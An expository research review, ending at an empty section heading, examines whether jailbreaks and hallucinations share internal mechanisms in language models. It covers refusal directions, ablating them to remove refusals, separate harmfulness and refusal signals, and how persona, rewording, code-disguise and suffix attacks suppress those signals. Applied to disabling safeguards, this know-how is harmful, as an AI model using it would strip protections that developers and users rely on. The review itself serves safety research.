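# Do safety failures and ordinary capability errors share internal mechanisms?

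## What it would mean for two failures to share a mechanism

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A safety failure occurs when the model does something its developers trained it not to do, such as helping with a harmful request. A capability error occurs when it tries to do a permitted task and gets it wrong. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, with different tests and remedies. They can use interpretability, which examines the computations inside a network as well as its answers, to investigate whether the two have a common cause.

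A user asks about the career of a scientist who never existed, and the model supplies a university, a field and a prize. This capability error is a hallucination, a fluent, false statement given as fact. Another user asks for help with something harmful and is refused, then reframes the request and gets the help. This is a safety failure, and an input written to produce it is a jailbreak. In both cases the model should have declined but answered instead, so perhaps both failures come from a single fault, a general tendency to supply whatever the prompt calls for.

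*From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations and jailbreaks have the same root cause. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by trigger and intent, because hallucinations arise when a model meets unfamiliar or incomplete input, while attackers cause jailbreaks on purpose. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, since the same internal weakness could be exposed both by accident and by attack. Chen and colleagues also note that a jailbroken answer can itself be a hallucination, harmful in tone but useless in content. Automatic graders may still count such an answer towards the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. Some of what researchers record as safety failure is therefore partly capability error.

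### The machinery

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, so the input to any component is the sum of what earlier components have written, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, while feed-forward neurons work on one position at a time. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) concludes that a neuron therefore cannot compare tokens to find the one that makes a request harmful, and can only transform or stabilise a harm signal that is already in the stream.

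Many concepts seem to correspond to directions, which are vectors in activation space along which a concept or behaviour varies. One direction might track how formal a text is, for instance. Researchers often look for a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input or output from internal activations. Linear probes work surprisingly well in many settings, though *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that these successes are mostly descriptive and don't explain why such a simple method can extract information so easily from a deep, nonlinear network.

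Probing only observes activations, while steering and ablation change them. If h is the activation and v is a direction of length one, steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which removes the part of h along v. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, treat these as complementary tests. Adding the direction shows whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it gives evidence on whether the behaviour needs it. Their results also give a reason not to infer a shared mechanism from similar outputs. A single direction controlled refusals of harmful requests in both models they tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Five directions together failed to reliably control general refusals, such as those a model produces when instructed to decline even harmless questions,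 although the two kinds of refusal read much alike.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units of analysis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of features, h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ, with only a few of the many thousands of features active. People can often interpret an SAE feature as a concept. Researchers ablate a feature by subtracting its term fᵢdᵢ from the residual stream.

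### Recognising a problem and acting on it

Each of the opening failures could happen at one of two points. In a recognition failure, the model does not internally represent that the request is harmful, or that it lacks the answer. In a response failure, the model represents the problem internally but does not act on it in its output.

The invented career would be a recognition failure if nothing inside the network marked the scientist's name as unknown, and a response failure if some signal did but the model wrote the biography anyway. Medical question answering may provide an example of a response failure. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a linear probe could partly tell correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.)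 Adding fixed directions to the residual stream did not correct the errors. But the signal is modest, and the correction may have failed only because the experimenters chose the wrong directions.

Safety failures divide in the same way. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes something like a recognition failure, in which steering models towards ordinary compliance moved their internal representations of harmful prompts towards the cluster of harmless ones. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports evidence against a recognition failure in several models that take images as well as text. Inside these models, successful jailbreaks stayed clearly separable from both benign and refused inputs. If a model had simply mistaken an attack for a harmless request, it should have represented the attack among the benign inputs. But this separation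 doesn't show that the models represented the attacks as harmful, because an attack may stand out only for being odd.

Safety failures and capability errors could share one part of a mechanism but not another. A model might have separate detectors for harm and for unfamiliar names, both of which trigger the same mechanism for declining to answer. A fault in that shared mechanism would then produce both jailbreaks and hallucinations, while a fault in either detector would produce only one of them.

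### Four senses of "shared"

People who say that two failures share a mechanism may mean that the same components are involved in both, or that one intervention changes both behaviours. They may make the stronger claim that the intervention changes both in the same direction, so that whatever makes the model make things up less often also makes it comply less with harmful requests. Or they may mean that both failures come from the same stage of training, either the initial training on text or the later training on instructions and safety.

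Two failures can easily share a mechanism in one of these senses but not in another. Both could date from the initial training and have no component in common. Two behaviours could depend on the same component in such a way that improving one worsens the other. An intervention can also change two behaviours that have no stable relation to each other. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to hallucinate less and measured what else changed. The models' political views also shifted, by as much as 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another. Siu and colleagues call this entanglement and make no claim about its cause, which seems right.

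### Why a probe is not enough

Much of the evidence in this area begins with a probe, but probe accuracy alone establishes none of the four, because information can be present in the activations without the model using it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this in BERT, an earlier language model, by removing a property from the model's representations and measuring how its predictions changed. How well a probe could read the property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it.

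Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that most of the SAE features a truth probe weighted heavily had little effect on the model's answers. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B to deceive and had it answer True or False to factual statements. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them, then ablated features in groups. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped about 1 per cent.

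Other results support this. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth perfectly, yet small pushes along its direction produced no ordered change in the answers. The model gave no truthful answers in that condition to begin with, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in them. In the medical experiments of *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, two sets of directions derived in different ways sorted failures into three kinds with accuracies of 51.2 and 51.5 per cent. The two sets pointed different ways despite their similar accuracy, so accuracy alone does not show which direction matters.

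If a probe trained on hallucinations also fires on jailbreaks, it may have learned to detect unusual prompts, since the prompts in both cases tend to be unusual. The result would not show whether the model uses the signal in either case, how changing the signal would affect either behaviour, or which stage of training produced it.

### Overlap and chance

The number of components two failures share is meaningful only when compared with the number expected by chance. For example, one experiment on a model with 1,024 attention heads (32 layers of 32) might list the 100 heads that matter most for refusal, and another the 100 that matter most for factual recall. If both lists were random, they would share about 10 heads on average (100 × 100 / 1,024), with a standard deviation of about 2.8 under the hypergeometric distribution. They would share 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so chance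 could easily explain an overlap of 12. It would be very unlikely to explain an overlap of 60, which is almost 18 standard deviations above the average.

The size of the pool matters as much as the count. The two rankings that Tiwari and colleagues compared also shared 12 of their top 100, but they drew on a pool of 16,384 features, so 12 is about twenty times the 0.61 expected by chance. In a case closer to safety, *NeuronTune* (2025) identified 2,000 safety neurons and 2,000 general-utility neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and reports an overlap of between 64 and 104, depending on the selection threshold. That model has 32 layers of 14,336 feed-forward neurons, so random sets of 2,000 would share about nine. The comparison is rough because the sizes of the sets also change with the threshold. The overlap is still well above chance, though it is only about 3 to 5 per cent of either set.

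Overlap above chance is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, the small subnetworks that suffice for a task, behind ten language tasks in five models. Nearly every pair of circuits overlapped more than random ones would, largely because every circuit included every feed-forward layer. Two unrelated tasks will pass a chance test for that reason alone. A fairer test would compare the overlap between refusal and factual recall with the overlap each has with a third, unrelated task. Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for grammar and word form did better on one another's tasks than on reasoning or factual tasks, although their components overlapped only slightly more with one another.

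Low overlap can also be misleading. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) used sparse probes to select neurons that predict hallucination in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The neurons selected on biomedical questions did not overlap at all with those selected on web questions. Yet the probe trained on web questions predicted hallucination on the biomedical ones with an AUROC of 0.81. When the activity of many neurons is correlated, a sparse probe picks one of them more or less arbitrarily.

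### Changing one behaviour without the other

Interventions give stronger evidence than probes or counts if the experimenter rules out general damage. Removing enough of a network will impair both refusals and arithmetic, whether or not they share a mechanism. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) encountered this problem in another field, when removing a core set of parameters severely impaired the models' general language ability. It used random removals as a control and recommends two more controls: varying the size of the lesion in steps, and comparing lesions that reduce general performance by the same amount.

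Steering experiments need the same kind of controls. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its attack success rate from 4 to 42 per cent. Across six models, steering towards other behaviours raised the rate by up to 57 per cent or lowered it by up to 50. It would be unreasonable to conclude that all these behaviours share a mechanism with refusal. If steering against hallucination changes how often a model refuses, the experimenter needs to compare that change with the effect of steering in random or irrelevant directions.

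Neuropsychologists face much the same difficulty with brain injuries, so they look for double dissociation, in which each of two abilities can fail without the other. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) gives the example of patients who can speak but not sing and others, with damage elsewhere, who can sing but not speak. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) applies the reasoning behind this test to people with severe language loss. If two abilities draw on the same resources, serious damage to one should always impair the other. A dissociation in only one direction is weaker evidence. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025), removing single units from a small network caused more errors on invented words than on real ones, and the reverse pattern did not appear, but this could simply mean that invented words are harder.

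In language models, a double dissociation would require one intervention that increases harmful compliance without changing factual accuracy, and another that reduces factual accuracy without weakening refusals. This would be good evidence for separate mechanisms, but not proof. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites a 1993 result by Plaut and Shallice, in which graded damage to a small network produced a double dissociation even though the network had no separate modules.

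Jin and colleagues' case for a common root meets these standards only moderately well. They worked with LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two small open models that take images and text. LLaVA answered 19.6 per cent of the questions correctly on HallusionBench, a test of hallucination. Two defences designed against jailbreaks raised that to 32.4 and 30.2 per cent, and two remedies designed against hallucination raised it to 42.8 and 35.6 per cent. In the other direction, a hallucination remedy called VCD cut the success rate of one jailbreak attack on MiniGPT-4 from 74.8 to 25.2 per cent, close to the 23.6 per cent reached with the best jailbreak defence. So single interventions improved both behaviours. But the comparison included no sham prompt or arbitrary change to the model's processing, so it doesn't show how much any disturbance would move these scores. It also covered only four methods, all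 of them remedies, so a dissociation was unlikely to appear.

Their theoretical argument is weaker. They model a jailbreak as an optimisation that makes a chosen harmful output more likely, and a hallucination as one that concentrates attention on a chosen position in the input. Over 80 optimisation steps on 50 common-sense questions, both losses fell and their gradients had a cosine similarity above 0.93. The fall in losses is expected, since the optimiser minimises them, and attention to a chosen position is only a stand-in for a false statement about the world. The assumptions are also hard to reconcile, because the result that the losses converge lets a weighting term λ go to zero, while the result that the gradients align requires λ to be large.

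### The 2023 account of jailbreaks

The best-known explanation of why jailbreaks work concerns training rather than components. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that safety training fails for two reasons. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt on which these aims conflict, so that refusing would go against what the model learned about obeying harmless instructions and continuing text plausibly. The second is mismatched generalisation. The initial training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model may be able to understand and carry out a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

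Wei and colleagues built attacks based on each idea and tried them on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 317 harmful requests not used to design the attacks, at least one of the three best attacks worked 96 per cent of the time against GPT-4 and 99 per cent against Claude. Control versions kept the form of an attack but changed the instruction that was supposed to make it succeed. Against GPT-4, this change cut the success rate from 22 to 6 per cent for one attack and from 25 per cent to zero for another. Some attacks that relied on encoded text failed against GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not read the encoding, but GPT-4 could and often complied. They concluded that scale alone would not fix either problem, and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

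Mismatched generalisation fits recognition failure fairly well, since a model may not recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, and competing objectives fits response failure. That mapping is loose, and Wei and colleagues could not have tested it, because they had no access to the models' internals. They did distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary error, writing that jailbreaks "aim to elicit unsafe capabilities rather than cause model errors". In a small experiment in their appendix, however, more than half of the attacks also led GPT-4 to invent personal details about itself, which it did not do when asked the questions plainly. The experiment used only two questions, and Wei and colleagues class this kind of invention among the behaviours that safety training is meant to prevent, so it is weak evidence about hallucination in general.

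*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats this account as a prominent hypothesis, but describes the specific reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

### What each answer predicts

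If one mechanism produces both failures, suppressing it should reduce both invented answers and harmful compliance, and amplifying it should increase both. These effects should grow with the strength of the intervention and exceed those of random interventions, and training against one failure should also reduce the other. *H-Neurons* (2025) makes a similar prediction about a small set of neurons that predict hallucination: if they encode over-compliance, suppressing them should improve a model's ability to refuse, question or resist when it should, while amplifying them should make it comply more, leaving it less reliable and less safe. If the mechanisms are separate, researchers should be able to find double dissociations, and a remedy for hallucination should have little effect on how often jailbreaks succeed. If the two failures share a component that affects them in opposite ways, a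 remedy for hallucination should weaken refusals, so developers who make a model more accurate would need to retest its refusals before releasing it.

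## The direction in activation space that controls refusal

To test whether refusal and accuracy depend on the same mechanisms, an experimenter needs a way to switch one off and measure the other. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the residual stream that was enough to turn refusal on or off.

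### Finding the direction and removing it

Their method is called difference in means. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream at the token positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. If μ is the mean activation on the harmful instructions at a given layer and position, and ν is the mean on the harmless ones, the candidate direction is

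r = μ − ν

Each layer and position yields its own candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues tested all the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the one whose removal suppressed refusal most, considering only directions that caused refusals when added and barely changed the model's response to harmless prompts when removed. They removed a direction by ablating it at every layer and position, so that the model could not represent anything along it.

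The main test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten kinds of harm. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, and removing the direction made refusals much rarer. In Llama-3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95 to 1 per cent, and the share of answers that a separate classifier rated safe fell from 97 to 15 per cent. Adding r at a single layer made refusals more common on 100 harmless instructions. With r added, Gemma 7B refused to give the physical benefits of yoga, answering that yoga could be dangerous.

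That reply suggests that the direction may represent something like danger, not only the act of declining. Arditi and colleagues do not settle what the direction represents, and later work separates a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues also examined four base models, which have had only the initial training on text and do not normally refuse harmful requests. Activations in these models already aligned with the direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. Safety training therefore seems to have attached refusal to a distinction the model had already learned.

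The word "single" in their title is a little too strong. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama-2 70B with the direction removed complied 62.9 per cent of the time without a system prompt, but only 4.4 per cent of the time with its default one, which includes safety guidance. For Qwen 72B, the system prompt made almost no difference. So at least in Llama-2, something other than this direction can still produce a refusal.

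Arditi and colleagues also examined a jailbreak that appends a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, the string reduced the activation's alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. In this test of one string on one small model, the attack worked much as ablating the refusal direction does.

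### What happened to the models' other abilities

If refusal and ordinary competence both depended on this direction, removing it should have made the models worse at everything. Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests on all 13 models before and after removing it, and the scores changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Test | Subject | Average change | Range | Models that fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
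| MMLU | general knowledge | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 | 9 of 13 |
| ARC | school science | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 | 9 of 13 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 | 10 of 13 |
| TruthfulQA | resisting common misconceptions | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 | 13 of 13 |

Most of the changes on the first three tests are too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception is Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K and by 2 points on MMLU. Yi 34B also lost 1.4 points on MMLU. Some of this stability comes from the selection procedure, which rejected any candidate direction that disturbed harmless prompts. But the procedure found an acceptable candidate in every model, which would have been difficult if refusal and arithmetic relied on the same mechanism. This is good evidence that errors of knowledge and arithmetic don't come from a failure of the mechanism that removing the refusal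 direction disrupts.

TruthfulQA scores, by contrast, fell for all 13 models. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen about once in 8,000 tries, though some of the models are related, so the true odds are less extreme. Arditi and colleagues attribute the fall to the test's content, which includes categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies that are close to what models are trained to refuse. In their example, a question presupposes that a government is covering up alien spacecraft. The original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, while the modified one conceded that there was no definitive proof but then offered reasons why a government might hide the truth.

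I would expect this explanation to be at least partly right on that example, but

 they report no scores by category, which would have tested it. It also doesn't count against a shared mechanism. Correcting a false premise is a way of declining to go along with the user, and a model that has lost the tendency to decline may both help with harmful requests and repeat popular falsehoods.

A second possibility is that difference in means picks up more than refusal. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in many ways, and all of those differences contribute to r. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to search for a direction that controls refusal and whose removal leaves answers to harmless instructions unchanged. In seven models, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3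 points, while removing the optimised direction lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4. The loss shrank by 40 per cent on average but did not disappear in any model. So a good part of the loss came from the extraction method, and the rest may come from removing refusal itself.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues also found that a model has many refusal directions. They looked for sets of perpendicular vectors b₁, …, bₙ such that every combination

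λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

controls refusal. These combinations form a cone, and each vector inside it causes refusal when added and suppresses it when removed. The coefficients cannot be negative because a negative one would push against refusal.

Removing one direction early in the network may change how strongly a perpendicular direction appears later, because later layers are nonlinear. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which intervening on one direction leaves the other unaffected. Several refusal directions met it, which they take as evidence that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Therefore, even if hallucination, a capability error, were unrelated to one refusal direction, it could still be linked to another. A cosine near zero also would not show that two directions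 are causally separate.

### "I won't" and "I can't"

Models also decline because they are unable to do something, or because a question doesn't give enough information. This kind of refusal is closer to capability error, since a model that should decline but answers anyway will usually make something up. Wording doesn't reliably show which kind of refusal it is. Gemma and Llama typically open a refusal of a harmful request with "I cannot", which could also express inability. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classified the reasons models give, 70 per cent of refusals cited ethics and 23 per cent gave no reason.

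Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal inside Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concerned harm, policy or professional advice. Two concerned inability, covering requests for something the model cannot produce, such as a drawing, and requests that treat it as a person with a body. Two concerned incomplete or indeterminate questions, and the last was over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For each kind, they computed the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts of that kind and 32 benign ones.

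In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crime were nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.92. The direction for harmful requests from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, had a cosine of only 0.30 with the direction for unsupported requests and 0.13 with the one for incomplete requests. Fresh samples of the same kind of prompt gave cosines of about 0.95 or more, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The choice of dataset may explain some of it, because the unsupported and incomplete requests all came from another dataset, CoCoNot. The direction for CoCoNot's own harmful requests was closer to the directions for those two, with cosines of 0.55 to 0.72.

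The directions looked much more alike when used for steering. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the main strength they report for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 per cent of the benign ones. Differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses nearly everything, so the weaker settings are more informative. At strength 30, the crime direction made the model refuse 98 per cent of harmful prompts and 66 per cent of benign ones. The direction for treating the model as a person gave almost the same trade-off, 100 and 66 per cent, but at twice the strength.

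The stated reason for refusing did change. When Gemma was steered along the direction for unsupported requests, it cited its own limitations every time it refused a harmful prompt. For example, it answered a prompt about stealing money by saying that it was a text-based AI without a body. When it was steered along the crime direction, 88 per cent of its refusals cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where steering along the direction for treating the model as a person still produced more safety reasons than any other kind.

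A little geometry shows how directions can differ and yet have the same effect. Suppose that each one mixes a common part g with a part sₖ peculiar to one kind of refusal:

rₖ = a·g + b·sₖ, with a² + b² = 1,

where g and all the sₖ are perpendicular and have length one. Two such directions have a cosine of a², so a cosine of 0.3 means that a is about 0.55. Steering along either with strength α moves the activation 0.55α along g, and a large enough α will cause refusal in both cases. Removing a direction is much less powerful. If a request of another kind activates g, ablating rₖ leaves 1 − a², or 70 per cent, of that common signal in place. Directions with this structure would look interchangeable under strong steering and distinct under ablation. Real networks are not this tidy, but the results follow the same pattern.

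In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions undid less than 15 per cent of refusals overall. Removing a direction built from a curated set of WildGuardMix prompts undid 96 per cent of refusals on grounds of harm or policy, but only 25 per cent of those for inability or underspecification. The gap was smaller in Qwen (92 and 76 per cent) and Llama (65 and 53 per cent), though some of the Llama prompts may be ones that the model never refused. The two kinds of refusal are therefore fairly distinct in Gemma but barely distinct in Llama.

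Joad and colleagues also report that a direction built from all 11 kinds undid 87 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 70 in Llama and 81 in Gemma, which they read as a sign of a shared core. According to their appendix, however, the 87 per cent came from the WildGuardMix direction, and the other two figures are the best of five draws from a filtered set of prompts. Directions drawn evenly from the 11 kinds averaged only 35, 38 and 46 per cent.

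Their other evidence for a core comes from SAEs. For each kind of refusal in Gemma, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, and kept the top 1,000. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. The rest were more specialised, such as those for legal disclaimers or requests to transcribe audio. This overlap is far beyond chance, but ten of the 11 kinds shared the same pool of benign prompts, which makes the lists more alike. Joad and colleagues also don't compare it with the overlap for a behaviour unrelated to refusal. Some shared features had different meanings in different datasets, such as one that responded to requests for defamatory writing in one and for unsupported media in another.

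### Not knowing and not being allowed

Two other studies compare harm with missing knowledge, which is even closer to hallucination. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the two refusal directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

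Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing, then specifies the reason in its last layers. The common direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two kinds of refusal separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. This fits the steering results, but the prompts may exaggerate the similarity. To match the topics, they drew both kinds of prompt from areas such as personal data and cybersecurity abuse, so a model asked for a fictional person's phone number might decline partly on privacy grounds.

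Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, took their knowledge questions from an ordinary trivia dataset and replaced real names with fictional ones. In Qwen3-4B, the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.19 with the harm direction. That is small, but larger than the cosine of about 0.02 typical of random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions. The contrast with Son and colleagues' 0.70 to 0.79 shows how much these figures depend on the prompts, which is a reason to give more weight to interventions.

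When Itai and colleagues steered along either direction, the model's rate of declining changed for both kinds of question, while random vectors had no effect. In one case, they asked who played a character who does not exist. The unmodified model said it did not recall her. Subtracting the harm direction, which weakens refusals of harmful requests, made the model hallucinate an answer, naming an actress who does not exist either.

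This is the most direct evidence so far that the two failures can share a mechanism. The shared part seems to be the one that stops an answer, since the triggers and stated reasons differ. However, Itai and colleagues measured only whether the model declined, not how accurate its other answers were. The result also applies only where the model would otherwise have declined, so it doesn't explain arithmetic errors or false answers that the model would not have withheld.

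## Recognising harm and refusing are separate signals

If hallucinations and jailbreaks share only the part of the mechanism that stops an answer, another part must register that a request is harmful. Alternatively, the refusal direction might encode both harmfulness and refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Because models usually refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, this comparison can't separate the two signals. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses cases where a model errs, by answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, to look for a harmfulness direction. This direction would track whether the model represents a request as harmful, regardless of whether it refuses.

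### Two positions in the prompt

A chat model receives the user's instruction inside a template whose last few tokens mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful instructions without these closing tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt. At both positions, the model has processed the entire request.

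At each position, Zhao and colleagues located two clusters, one of harmful instructions that the model refused and one of harmless instructions that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless instructions that it refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last token of the prompt, the grouping followed the model's behaviour instead, so harmful instructions that it answered were grouped with the harmless ones it answered.

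The harmfulness direction is the difference between the cluster centres at the last instruction token. In Llama-2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the directions' effects from refusals alone. They therefore followed the instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No".

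| Instruction | Unsteered reply | Steered along harmfulness | Steered along refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, such as baking a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

Adding the refusal direction pushed the reply towards "No", even when "No" was false. If that direction carried a judgement of harm, adding it should have pushed the reply towards "Certainly", which meant the request was harmful. The harmfulness direction could change the judgement from harmless to harmful or from harmful to harmless.

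A reader of the online version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that a model that answers "No" has not refused anything. The reply was that the refusal direction mostly makes a model produce words of refusal, and that without the forced choice a steered model might either decline or say something like "No". So it remains unclear whether these models represent declining as anything deeper than a way to begin a reply. This may also explain why Gemma called yoga dangerous when steered towards refusal, since it could have been pushed into starting a refusal and then given danger as the reason. The experiment still separates the two directions, because they had opposite effects on the same question.

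The online version also reports that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* likewise found that subcategories of harm did not converge on one direction in that open model. Several detectors may therefore contribute to the same refusal response, and a detector of missing knowledge could be one of them.

### What different attacks suppress

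On jailbreak prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was generally low, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some attacks. Those attacks produced response failures. They also built a classifier from the model's own harmfulness signal and tested it on prompts that had already jailbroken the model. For persuasion attacks on Qwen2, the classifier was right 75 per cent of the time, against 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The harmfulness signal also changed little when they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful instructions, so the training seems to have affected whether the model refused more than whether it recognised harm.

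In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals under three classes of attack, as groundwork for a training method that ties them together. They extracted a direction for each signal from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at the same two positions that Zhao and colleagues used. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between them stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rose sharply only at layer 28. The middle layers of Llama may therefore hold something like a combined signal, but this isn't a general feature of language models.

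One attack gave the model a persona to adopt, another reworded the request, and a third disguised it as a programming task. At layer 27 of Llama, before the model had written anything, successful attacks left different traces:

| Class of attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | active | suppressed |
| Rewording | suppressed, below the level for benign prompts | active |
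| Disguise as code | suppressed | suppressed |

The persona and rewording attacks together show that each signal can be present without the other, which resembles a double dissociation. The evidence is weaker than that, because Chua and colleagues observed projections here but did not intervene on them. The persona attack fits what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, and the rewording attack, which disguises the request, fits what they call mismatched generalisation.

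The rewording attack succeeded even though it activated the measured refusal direction, so a model can comply while its activations point partly along that direction. *HARC*, however, reports that successful attacks suppress this direction. The activation may have been too weak to cause a refusal, or the attack may have suppressed one of the other refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues describe.

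The traces also depend on the model. In Qwen, the persona and rewording attacks both produced moderate to high activation along both directions, and only the disguised request looked benign. Some variation is likely even between models trained on the same data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to small models from 75 pretraining runs and compared how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Failure rates correlated at 0.984 between two models built from the same run, and at 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data. Results from one Llama model show how attacks can affect the two directions, but the pattern may differ somewhat in another model.

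### Recognition that returns too late

Chua and colleagues then looked for the two signals in the first 32 tokens of the reply, using new harmfulness and refusal directions. They obtained harmful replies by ablating the original refusal direction. The new harmfulness direction was the average activation on these replies minus the average on benign replies, and the new refusal direction was the average on refusals minus the average on the harmful replies. Both signals were strong under the persona and rewording attacks, as they were for plainly harmful prompts, but only moderate for the disguised request. In the rewording case at least, the model had failed to recognise the request as harmful and then apparently recognised the harm in its own answer while writing it. Chua and colleagues conclude that the signal comes too late to change a reply the model has already committed to.

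Two measurement choices make the recovery look as strong as possible. First, the main comparison reads each class of attack at the token where its signal peaks. Second, the new harmfulness direction comes from harmful text, so any harmful text should activate it to some extent, whether or not the model treats it as a reason to stop. The strong refusal signal is harder to explain away, because its direction points from harmful replies towards refusals, and these replies were not refusals.

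### Languages the model barely understands

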